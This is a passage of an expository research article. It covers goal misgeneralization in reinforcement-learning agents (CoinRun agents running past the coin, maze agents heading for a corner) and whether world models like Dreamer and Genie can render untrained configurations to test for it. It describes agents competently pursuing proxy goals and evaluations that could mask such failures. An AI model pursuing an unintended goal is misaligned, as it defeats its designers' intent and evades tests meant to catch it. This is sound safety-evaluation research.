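# Whether learned world models can render environment configurations absent from their training data

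## Goal misgeneralization and the proposal to test for it in imagination

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Engineers can use one to train or test an agent without a real robot, road or game. A tester might also use the model to generate situations the agent has never met, which is useful because some faults appear only in such situations. But the world model is also trained on limited data, so it may depict an unfamiliar situation wrongly.

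### Policies, rewards and world models

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (in a video game, usually the pixels on the screen), chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy, nowadays nearly always a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations. Training adjusts the network to maximize the average total reward per episode, with later rewards counting slightly less. The designer writes a reward function to match an intended goal, but the training procedure does not include the goal itself. The network learns whatever behavior earned reward in the situations that training happened to contain.

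A world model learns from records of actions and what happened after them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines one part of the model that condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state, and another that takes that state and a possible action and returns a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward. Chaining these predictions produces an imagined rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the model first encodes a starting observation. The policy then picks an action and the model predicts the next internal state, and these two steps repeat for as long as the user wants. The loop doesn't use the real environment after the starting observation. A decoder can turn the internal states back into pictures.

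Dreamer and Genie are the best-known families of learned world models. Dreamer predicts future states in a compact internal representation and trains its policy on the resulting rollouts. Genie, from Google DeepMind, learned from unlabelled video to generate scenes that respond to a player's actions. Its successor, *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), builds a navigable world from a text prompt, renders it at 24 frames per second, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes.

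### A coin that moves

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left of a level and must pass fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin gives a reward. A program generates each level from a random seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The paper used CoinRun to measure overfitting. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new ones, and a gap was still visible at 16,000 training levels. However, the new levels came from the same generator, so the coin was always at the far right in those too.

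In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where the coin, worth 10 points, was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The policy had learned to go right, which had earned exactly the same reward in training as getting the coin.

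This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. "Go right" is the proxy goal, an unintended goal that earned as much reward as the intended one during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same coin example to distinguish this from goal misspecification, where the designer gives the agent a flawed goal. Langosco and colleagues add that, in practice, an agent with a misspecified reward scores well on that reward while doing something unwanted, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

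The policy might have learned to go to the end wall rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies in the same training run.

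Scores alone are a poor way to detect the failure, because a policy that ignores the coin will often run into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent with the same recipe and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that picked at random among rightward moves got it in 55.50%, and the best coin-seeking agent they could build reached 71.70%, only about 16 points more than the baseline. Watching the agent was more informative. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

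In a cleaner check, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*) reproduced the failure with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten training runs and testing each on 1,000 episodes. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been hitting the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that baseline predicts, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. The two teams scored their runs differently, and their figures do not correspond exactly.

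Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in this game by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, and more randomization reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

The problem was harder to fix in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer always worked.

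### A wrong goal or plain incompetence

Many policies fail in unfamiliar situations without pursuing any goal, which is different from competently pursuing the wrong one. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view is flipped upside down, the agent gets stuck near the top of the map and earns roughly zero reward. When the expert is replaced with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows it skilfully around every obstacle. It keeps collecting penalties, although it can observe them, and does far worse than an agent acting at random.

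Shah and colleagues therefore require that the policy still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would bring the ability out. Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical criterion. They compare how probable the policy's path is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents with how probable it is under a mixture of "devices", which are fixed rules that link observations to actions. If the reward is low and the goal-seeking mixture explains the path better, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. On a 20-by-20 grid, paths leading straight to the wrong square got a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. Paths that began at a random square and wandered at random, following a memorized route to the goal only if they happened to cross it, got 0.0674. Langosco and colleagues constructed these paths by hand to fit each description. The calculation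 quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, as they concede, and in practice people judge by looking at the behaviour.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies in small mazes usually behave consistently even in unfamiliar situations, which suggests that wrong goals are more than a curiosity. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered each agent all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, many of them new. If an agent has stable preferences, a single score per object should predict its choices. Scores from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest.

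Which feature an agent learns to follow is harder to predict. For Brown and Young's agents, shape mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It favoured colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time.

The distinction is harder to draw in robotics. Current robot policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and according to *RageVLA* (2026), recent ones succeed well over 90% of the time on LIBERO, the usual benchmark for them. But strong models collapse on a variant of the benchmark that moves the objects or alters the task. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), two versions of a policy scored 0% on all five tasks when two objects swapped places. A robot arm that reaches for the old spot could be replaying a memorized movement or competently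 pursuing the goal "go to that spot", and a success rate of zero is consistent with both. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) attributes such failures to instruction shortcuts, where the wording of the command overrides what the camera shows, which looks more like pursuit of a proxy goal than a breakdown in competence.

If a policy plans with an internal model of its environment, improving that model normally makes the policy less clumsy. However, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model can increase goal misgeneralization if the policy's internal notion of reward is wrong, because the policy then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

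### Why training lacks the revealing case

A distinguishing configuration is an arrangement of the environment in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour. CoinRun with the coin halfway along is one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the idea exact. Write $\theta$ for a level, $R$ for the true goal, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under $R$ in that level. The level is non-distinguishing if

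$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Such a level gives training no reason to discourage perfect pursuit of the proxy.

From this they derive a condition under which the proxy can survive. Rewards are scaled so that a level yields between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training stops within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum without reaching it exactly, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may return the proxy-following policy. If a share $\beta$ of levels are distinguishing after deployment and the policy loses more than $C$ on each, its average loss exceeds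 $\beta C$, which can be large. The theorem establishes that this can happen, but whether it does depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers the extreme case, where exactly the same policies are best for two goals on every training input. If a procedure can return any capable agent that does well on those inputs, it may return one that follows the wrong goal on other inputs.

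If configurations that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one had been common in training, pursuing the proxy would have lost reward in them, and training would have pushed the policy away from it. A policy that still has a proxy goal was therefore probably trained on few or no such configurations. The share needed to prevent the failure varies. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, ordinary training produced the failure until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total when the proxy was a corner of the maze or collecting keys that open chests. About 1% was enough to prevent it when the proxy was a dish on which the cheese usually lay. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, though Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share above zero.

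Goal misgeneralization can occur even when nobody deliberately fixes a feature of the environment, such as the position of a coin. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples, and shields against monsters, in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. The training episodes were so short that the agent had rarely encountered a world without monsters. Shah and colleagues note that any training setup holds many features fixed without anyone deciding to, and that designers would struggle to anticipate all the kinds of variety that matter.

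### Ways of being absent

A dataset's support is the set of states, actions and combinations of them that occur in it. A configuration can fall outside the support in different ways, and CoinRun can illustrate them all.

- A new combination of familiar elements: the coin halfway along a level. Training showed coins, and it showed the middles of levels, but never together. The cheese away from its corner is a case of the same kind.
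- A new layout: the familiar platforms and pits in an arrangement that none of the training levels resembled, such as a path that doubles back so that the character must go left to reach the coin.
- A new object, whose appearance occurs nowhere in the data. Brown and Young's test mazes included a colour and two shapes that none of their agents had trained on.
- A physical value outside the trained range: gravity at half strength, say, or enemies at twice their usual speed.
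- A changed rule. The permeable wall is one, since in every training level walls had stopped the character.

The boundaries between these cases are not sharp, since a level three times the usual length could count as a new layout or as an extreme value. But a world model can render the coin halfway along the level by recombining things it has data on, while a changed rule requires it to predict events that contradict all its data.

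It also matters whether the configuration is missing from the policy's training data, the world model's, or both. In the usual Dreamer setup, the two learn from the same experience, so anything missing for the policy is also missing for the model. A model trained on a broad collection of video may have data on many things the policy never encountered. Collecting more gameplay does not always supply the missing configuration. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) describes Genie-style models of CoinRun, one trained on data from a random agent and the other on data from a trained agent. The trained agent sees more of each level, but standard CoinRun puts the coin at the far right regardless of which agent is playing.

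### The proposal as an argument

Langosco and colleagues could move the coin by editing the game's code, but a real kitchen can't be changed that way. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) argues that running hardware trials in enough situations is impractical, and that staging a dangerous scene can endanger the robot and people nearby. In a conventional physics simulator, someone must build every object, soft materials are hard to simulate accurately, and making the images realistic enough can take months. The paper instead starts with a photograph of the robot's table. An image-editing model adds a new object, a distracting toy or a coloured backdrop, and the policy then runs inside a video world model that takes the edited picture as its first frame.

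Others have similar plans. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) presents world models as a check that takes few resources to run before deployment. Its example is a system that inserts new objects to test whether a policy handles colours or shapes better, which resembles the choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) treats ranking policies inside a world model as a separate research area. Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest that Genie 3 could help evaluate agents and "explore their weaknesses", and its users can already add new objects or change the weather by text while a scene is running.

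Wang and colleagues call this use of a world model "model-mediated evaluation". They argue that its value as evidence depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the system under test and whether the simulated conditions cover the relevant ones. They add that a physics simulator may have explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator relies on assumptions about its data and about how it generalizes beyond that data.

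The proposal depends on five premises when applied to goal misgeneralization. Suppose a tester suspects that a CoinRun policy has only learned to move right. The tester has a world model of the game but cannot edit the game itself.

1. The tester can specify the distinguishing configuration, so that the rollout starts from a level with the coin halfway along.
2. The world model represents that configuration: the coin is present in its internal state, in the right place, and stays there.
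3. The model's dynamics respond correctly there. Touching the coin ends the level, jumping over it leaves it behind, and pits and enemies work as usual.
4. The policy acts in the rendered world as it would in the real one.
5. Someone can tell when any of premises 1 to 4 fails.

If all five hold, a policy would do the same thing in the real game as in imagination, whether it runs past the coin or collects it. The rendering only has to be faithful, meaning that it matches the real environment in everything that determines the outcome of the test, so a wrongly coloured sky would matter only if the policy reacts to the sky.

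If a premise fails, the test can fail a sound policy or pass a faulty one. If the coin fades from the model's internal state after a few frames, the test becomes the invisible-coin experiment, in which even a sound policy can only run right and so appears faulty. If the model instead reverts to the layout in its training data and puts the coin by the end wall, the faulty policy collects it and passes. Both rollouts could look plausible on screen, as hallucinations often do, so the argument needs the fifth premise as well as the other four.

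The first premise also assumes that the tester knows which configuration to ask for or has a search procedure to find it. For CoinRun, testers now know to move the coin. The following sections examine the premises in turn, starting with how a tester gets a new configuration into a world model.

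## How a new configuration is put into a world model

To test a world model on a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along, a tester must first give the model that level, and the options depend on how the model produces scenes. A Dreamer model continues from frames of the environment it was trained on, while the recent Genie models can also start from a text description.

### DreamerV3

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, built the third version of Dreamer around a recurrent state-space model, a network that carries a running memory from one step to the next. Write $x_t$ for the frame at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $\phi$ for the network's weights. The parts are then

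$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{(recurrent state)}\\
z_t &\sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) && \text{(inferred latent)}\\
\hat z_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t) && \text{(predicted latent)}\\
(\hat r_t, \hat c_t, \hat x_t) &\sim \mathrm{heads}_\phi(h_t, z_t) && \text{(reward, continuation flag, decoded frame)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The recurrent state $h_t$ is a memory of earlier frames and actions. The latent $z_t$ is a compressed code for the current frame, which an encoder infers from the frame and $h_t$. The predicted latent $\hat z_t$ is an estimate of that code from $h_t$ alone. The last line represents three separate prediction heads, which are small networks that use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and an image.

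The model uses $z_t$ while it receives real frames and $\hat z_t$ in imagination, so everything new in an imagined scene comes from $p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$. Training penalizes the gap between this distribution and the encoder's when the gap exceeds a small threshold. In ordinary CoinRun, frames from the middle of a level never contain a coin, so training only pushed the predictor toward mid-level frames without coins. It isn't clear from the equations whether a coin placed there would remain over the next few steps.

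The predicted latent is also a random draw. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* points out, one starting point can therefore lead to several plausible futures. A tester should run the same start many times, because the coin could persist in some rollouts and vanish in others.

Dreamer's policy acts on $h_t$ and the latent, not on the decoded frames, so a coin in the frame the tester sees is good evidence, but not proof, that the policy's input represented a coin. A policy that takes pixels as input, like the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues, would need the decoded frames.

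The reward predictor, the head that produces $\hat r_t$, may be unreliable in this kind of test. If trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, it could predict reward at the spot in front of the end wall, as Langosco and colleagues' critic learned to assign that spot a high value. Checking whether the character gets the coin is safer than adding up imagined rewards.

Dreamer starts its imagined rollouts from frames replayed from the agent's earlier experience and, during training, runs them for 16 steps. To show longer predictions, Hafner and colleagues gave the model five real frames and all the later actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames of a 3D maze and of a four-legged robot.

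### Dreamer 4

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced the running memory with a larger model trained in two stages. They first trained a tokenizer, which encodes frames into latents and decodes them back, to reproduce video accurately. During this stage they hid a random share of each image, up to 90%, which made the full model's generated videos more spatially consistent. They then froze the tokenizer and trained a dynamics model to predict the next latent from earlier latents and actions. The dynamics model is a transformer, a network that relates each element of a sequence to the earlier ones, so it can use the recent frames themselves, not just one summary of them.

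The dynamics model generates each frame by starting with random noise and removing it in four passes, guided by the previous frames and the actions. Each finished frame then becomes input for the next, so errors can accumulate. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap found that they could limit this by having the network predict the clean latent directly, instead of the direction from noise to data as earlier models of this type do. They also add a little noise to past frames, which makes the model less sensitive to errors in the frames it has generated.

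The resulting model is accurate enough to train a policy. It learned to render block breaking, tool use and crafting tables from a fixed set of Minecraft recordings. A policy that practised only inside the model then obtained diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The model's reported weaknesses are a short memory and imprecise predictions of what the player is carrying.

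Dreamer 4 accepts written tasks, but the text reaches only the policy and the reward predictor, so the task can affect the predicted frames only through the policy's actions. Hafner and colleagues call this separation crucial to keep the model from confusing cause and effect. A tester needs it too, because if the instruction "get the coin" could influence the scene directly, the model might put a coin wherever the policy was heading.

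Neither version of Dreamer has an input for describing a scene. Users can give either version frames and actions, or change its latents directly.

### Genie

Internet videos of games don't record which buttons the players pressed. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the first in the Genie family, solved this problem with a latent action model. This network takes the frames so far plus the next one, and must summarize the latest change as one of only eight codes. A decoder then has to rebuild the next frame from the earlier frames and the code, so the code comes to carry what can't be predicted from the earlier frames. In a platform game, that is usually the player's move.

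The other two parts resemble Dreamer 4's. A tokenizer turns each frame into discrete tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024, and a dynamics model uses the earlier tokens and a latent action to fill in the next frame's tokens over 25 rounds. A user plays by supplying a picture as the first frame and picking a number from 0 to 7 at each step.

This makes it awkward to test an existing policy, because someone first has to work out which code corresponds to which of the game's buttons. Bruce and colleagues liken this to learning a new controller, and found that each code keeps its meaning from one scene to another. Genie also has no reward predictor, so a person or another program must judge the outcome. It works on sequences of 16 frames at 10 frames per second, which gives it at most 1.6 seconds of history, so a coin that has been off the screen for two seconds is no longer in its input.

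Google DeepMind (2024) moved to 3D with Genie 2, which generates an environment from a single picture and takes keyboard and mouse input. Genie 3 followed in August 2025, with text prompts and a much longer memory. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, it can recall what a place looked like up to a minute earlier, although inaccuracies tend to accumulate in any world generated frame by frame. It can also recall changes made by particular interactions for up to a minute, according to Google DeepMind's product page, *Create your own worlds*.

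Parker-Holder and Fruchter contrast Genie 3 with methods that store an explicit 3D representation of a scene. Genie 3 generates each frame from the description, the user's actions and the previous frames. A tester therefore has no list of objects and coordinates to edit.

Google released Genie 4 on October 28, 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports more realistic physics and the first native audio in one of Google's real-time world models. Google DeepMind's official page, *Genie 4*, describes one Gemini model that anchors the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour, and others that interpret prompts and plan events. According to 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a Chinese press report, the researchers call it a hybrid world model because it combines a language model with a diffusion generator (one that makes images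 by removing noise). For example, if a stove catches fire, the planning model can make smoke and then sprinklers follow.

How long a Genie 4 scene holds together is a little unclear. 虎嗅网 cites a figure of up to two minutes from The Verge, while the official page gives around a minute of continuous interaction. Google DeepMind acknowledges that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer runs, after several complex edits by prompt, or when the user moves around the scene. A CoinRun test involves moving through the scene the whole time, but it only needs a few seconds if the rollout starts near the coin.

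The Genie 4 robotics demonstration would make a poor test of a policy. In it, Gemini 4 Argon writes a step-by-step plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders. Parker-Holder and Fruchter stress that Genie 3, by contrast, has no information about the agent's goal and simulates only the effects of its actions. Captions are fine for producing examples of a task going well, but a scene generator given the next intended step could show that step succeeding whatever the policy did, which would hide the failures a tester is looking for.

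World models may also be imprecise. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap wrote in 2025 that models like Genie 3 still struggle with the exact physics of object interactions and with game mechanics. They were promoting a rival approach from the same company, Google DeepMind, and their criticism predates Genie 4. But Google DeepMind itself lists complex interactions between users, several agents and a shared environment as unsolved.

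### Checking that a configuration is absent

DreamerV3 learns from its own experience in one environment. If engineers train it on CoinRun, they can write a short script that searches every level in the training log for a coin anywhere but next to the end wall. If the script finds none, the mid-level coin is absent from the data, and any success in rendering it is generalization. This check requires the complete log, including old experience that the training program would normally overwrite.

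Checking that a configuration is absent remains feasible for larger collections if they have been catalogued. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses a Dreamer 4-style model whose training data cover 200 tasks with 260 episodes each, and identifies ten test tasks that have no episodes in the collection. Six are variants of training tasks with a different background, object or maze, and four are new environments. This is a weaker kind of absence than in CoinRun, since a "new" maze may share most of its corridors with a maze in another task, but anyone with the data can check for such overlap.

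It is hard to check whether a configuration is absent from Genie's training data. Bruce and colleagues collected 55 million 16-second clips by searching for keywords related to platform games, then filtered them down to 6.8 million, or 30,000 hours from hundreds of games. A program could search the clips for coins in unusual places, but it would have to recognize coins in hundreds of art styles and decide which games are similar enough to count. Bruce and colleagues prompted their main model only with pictures unlike its training data, such as photographs, sketches and computer-generated images. A photograph of a real place is a new kind of picture for a model trained on platform games, but its arrangement of ledges and gaps may be common in those games.

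Outsiders can't search the training data of Genie 3 or Genie 4 for a given configuration, because the announcements don't itemize that data. Genie 4 also draws on Gemini models, each with its own training data.

Genie's training data probably includes many mid-level coins, since platform games commonly scatter coins through their levels. But in most of these games, touching a coin adds to a score and play continues, whereas in CoinRun it ends the level. A Genie-style model might therefore draw the coin correctly but get its effect wrong. A Dreamer model trained on CoinRun has the opposite problem. In its data, touching a coin always ended the level, but no coins appeared in the middle.

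A tester who only wants a correct rendering doesn't need to know whether the configuration was in the training videos, but the answer affects what a success implies about the model's other abilities. If Genie renders a mid-level coin well, that is weak evidence that it could render something no video has shown.

The two families may also converge. Dreamer 4 can learn from video even when only a small part of it has action labels, and Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap would like to use varied web videos in future. A Dreamer trained on such videos would be about as hard to audit as Genie.

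### Asking for the coin

CoinRun's screen shows only the part of the level around the character, so a coin halfway through the level is not in the opening frame. If the rollout starts from that frame, the model has to generate the rest of the level as the character advances, and a Dreamer model will base it on training levels that all had the coin at the end. A tester who starts the rollout from an image should therefore use one from partway through the level, a few steps before the coin.

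By default, Dreamer starts from real frames. The tester plays the actual game to a point near the coin, passes the last few frames and actions to the model, and lets the policy take over in imagination. Jha and colleagues supply up to 24 preceding frames. These frames fix everything visible and, because there are several, how fast things are moving. The model still has to generate whatever is off screen and everything that happens next. Frames can convey a rule only if they show it in operation, for instance if the character has just walked through a permeable wall. Even then, the model would have to keep applying a rule that all of its training contradicts.

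Starting the world model from a real frame requires a real level with the coin in the middle. Anyone who has that level can run the policy in it directly and doesn't need the world model. A real frame is still useful when people can photograph a situation but shouldn't let the robot act in it, such as a toddler standing next to a hot pan. It's also the best way to check the world model, since the tester can let the real game continue and compare it with the model's output.

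An edited image avoids the problem. The tester copies the coin from a frame at the end of a level and pastes it onto a platform in an ordinary frame from the middle of one, much as the Veo robot evaluations start from edited photographs. Genie models suit this method well because they accept images as prompts. The first one accepted hand-drawn sketches. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) introduced a public prototype where users can build Genie 3 worlds from images as well as text. One of Google's sample prompts for Genie 4 is an instruction to use a reference picture as the exact first frame.

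An edited picture fixes the coin's appearance and its exact pixel position. The model determines whether the coin stays there and what happens when the character touches it, because a still picture can't specify rules. The encoder must also preserve the coin, and it sometimes loses small objects. Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, note that Dreamer, which has to reproduce whole images, can miss things essential to the task when the scene contains visual distractions.

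Editing one frame is probably not enough for Dreamer, because the latent $z_t$ depends on both the new frame and the memory $h_t$, which comes from earlier frames in which the platform was empty. Dreamer 4 has a similar problem because the unedited frames are still in its input. The tester should paste the coin into every frame of the lead-in where its platform is visible, and shift it as the view scrolls.

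The natural way to give Genie 3 or Genie 4 a new configuration is to describe it in text. This doesn't work for Dreamer 4, because its written task doesn't affect the frames it generates. According to *Create your own worlds*, a Genie 3 prompt has two main parts, the world and the character. For CoinRun, the prompt might describe a side-on platform game with spiked enemies, a small character running right, and a single gold coin on a ledge halfway through. This specifies which things should be present and roughly where, but leaves the length of the gaps, the speed of the enemies, the height of a jump and all of the artwork to the model. That's a serious drawback for a policy that has only seen CoinRun's own graphics. If the policy ran past the coin, it might have failed to recognize it.

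Google's sample prompts for Genie 4 suggest that text controls a scene only loosely. One specifies exactly two axolotls and repeats near the end that there must be no more. Another specifies that everything is made of stained glass, then separately excludes real grass, real water and a normal sky. The people who wrote these prompts probably weren't confident that the model would follow an instruction given only once.

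Unlike a picture, text can state a rule in advance, such as "touching the coin ends the level", though the model may not follow it. One sample prompt places collectible, coin-like targets along a ski course but doesn't specify what should happen when the skier reaches one. The model must then generate whatever its training videos made most likely, which for coins is probably a sound effect and a higher score.

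A tester with access to a model's internals could edit the latent directly. This works in principle for Dreamer, but it is hard to find which numbers represent the coin because they are unlabeled. One method would be to encode a frame with the coin in an ordinary spot and the same frame without it, subtract the second latent from the first, and add the difference to the latent of another scene. But a tester who can make those two frames can probably make the edited image too. The sum may also be a latent that no real frame would produce, and the dynamics model has not been trained on such latents.

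Jha and colleagues re-encode each frame's latent into four groups, according to whether the content responds to the agent's actions and whether it helps to predict reward. The original decoder can turn the four groups back into an image. When they changed only the background of a scene, most of the resulting change fell outside the two reward-related groups. They use this encoding for planning, but it would also make latent editing easier, because a tester could try swapping backgrounds while leaving the rest alone.

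Moving a coin would be harder. Each group is a fresh encoding of the whole frame, so no single number holds the coin's position. The end wall also predicts CoinRun's reward as well as the coin does, so training doesn't particularly favor encoding the coin in the reward-related groups. Editing a latent can't change a rule, because it changes only the state of the scene at one moment, and the rules for how states develop are in the dynamics model's weights.

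The remaining route is to prompt an event during the run, which Genie 3 and Genie 4 both allow. While the character is running, the tester types "a gold coin appears on the next platform". The tester can wait for the right surroundings and controls roughly when the coin appears, but the model determines its exact position, size and appearance, much as it does with an opening prompt. In a conference abstract, Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe such events as a way to model counterfactuals. A tester could compare runs from the same starting scene with and without the coin. If the policy moved the same way in both, it would seem to be ignoring the coin, but a single pair of runs would be unreliable because runs vary randomly.

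However, a coin that suddenly appears doesn't quite match the configuration the tester wanted, because a policy might react to the change on screen when it would have ignored a coin that had been there from the start. Google DeepMind also warns of drift after several complex edits, so a tester would be wise to prompt only one event.

A tester can use event prompts in place of a rule, but then the tester is the one applying it. 虎嗅网 describes a user's video of a mouse in a suit on a tea table. The user typed that the mouse grows wings, and it did. The user then typed that it flies up, and it flew up and landed on a coffee cup. The video doesn't show that the winged mouse could have flown in Genie 4 without the second prompt. Similarly, a tester could type "the level ends" when the character touches the coin, and the screen would show the correct outcome even though the tester had supplied it.

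Some of these routes can be combined. Genie 4 accepts both an image and text, so a tester could give it an edited CoinRun frame for the layout and artwork, and state in the prompt that touching the coin ends the level. Neither input specifies CoinRun's jump height or enemy speed, and if the model gets those wrong, a policy that pursues the coin may still fall into a pit on the way.

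## Familiar elements in new combinations

The difficulty of rendering a coin halfway along a level depends on what the world model's training data lack. The data may include every element of the scene but never in that combination, or one element may have a value that never appears in the data.

### Support, product and gap

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, define this difference precisely. They describe an environment by factors $z_1,\dots,z_K$, such as an object's position or a joint's angle, plus the action $a$. The joint support $\mathcal C^{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of full combinations $(z_1,\dots,z_K,a)$ that occur in the training data. The support of a single factor, $\mathcal Z_k^{\mathrm{tr}}$, is the set of values that factor takes at any moment of any recording, whatever the others are at the time, and $\mathcal A^{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the same for actions. The product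 of these sets,

$$\mathcal C^{\times} = \mathcal Z_1^{\mathrm{tr}} \times \cdots \times \mathcal Z_K^{\mathrm{tr}} \times \mathcal A^{\mathrm{tr}},$$

contains every combination of familiar values. The gap, $\mathcal C^{\times} \setminus \mathcal C^{\mathrm{tr}}$, contains the combinations of familiar values that never occurred together. Anything outside the product has at least one value that is new.

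A mouse and a piece of cheese on a 5 by 5 grid have 25 × 25 = 625 joint positions. Suppose the mouse visits all 25 cells during training but the cheese is always in the top right corner. Familiar positions can then be combined in only 25 ways, and training covers all of them. Moving the cheese to the centre gives its position a new value. This is harder than anything AnyGoal tests, because every AnyGoal task combines familiar values. Nam and colleagues count something as a factor only if it varies in training, so the cheese would not appear in their notation.

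This count may seem too strict, since the data contain both cheese and the centre cell. Whether it is depends on the network. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so it can treat cheese in the centre much like cheese in the corner. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, suggest that such a built-in bias could let a model handle some positions missing from its data, but their guarantees don't assume one.

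Suppose the training data also includes recordings in which the mouse stays in the bottom left corner while the cheese sits in each of the 24 cells it has not yet occupied, including the mouse's. The cheese's position now has 25 familiar values, so the product grows to all 625 joint positions. The joint support grows only to 25 + 24 = 49, which leaves a gap of 576. Cheese in the centre with the mouse beside it is now a new combination of familiar positions, whereas before these 24 recordings the cheese's central position was itself unfamiliar.

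In real mazes the extra positions often cluster. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a policy from Langosco and colleagues that was trained with cheese placed anywhere in the top right 5 by 5 cells. Cheese near the opposite corner would be in a new position for a world model trained on the same mazes. The policy headed for the top right corner in some test mazes and for the cheese in others, so a tester would have to render many layouts.

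Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead put the cheese at a random spot with probability $\alpha$ and in a fixed corner otherwise. On the 5 by 5 grid, any $\alpha$ above zero would eventually produce every combination of mouse and cheese positions, provided the mouse roams. But at $\alpha$ = 1%, each cell other than the corner would hold the cheese in only one level out of 2,500. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) distinguish rare scene-action pairs from missing ones. Giving a rare pair more weight in training helps. A missing pair can't be weighted, so someone has to carry out the action for real and record the result. The model's own rollouts are no substitute, because they add no evidence.

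Only the world model should train on the added recordings, because a policy that also trained on them might lose the proxy goal the tester hoped to expose.

### Why accuracy on the training data is not enough

The training loss measures prediction error only at points in the joint support of the training data. Two models can therefore make the same predictions on all the training data but different ones for unseen combinations of familiar elements.

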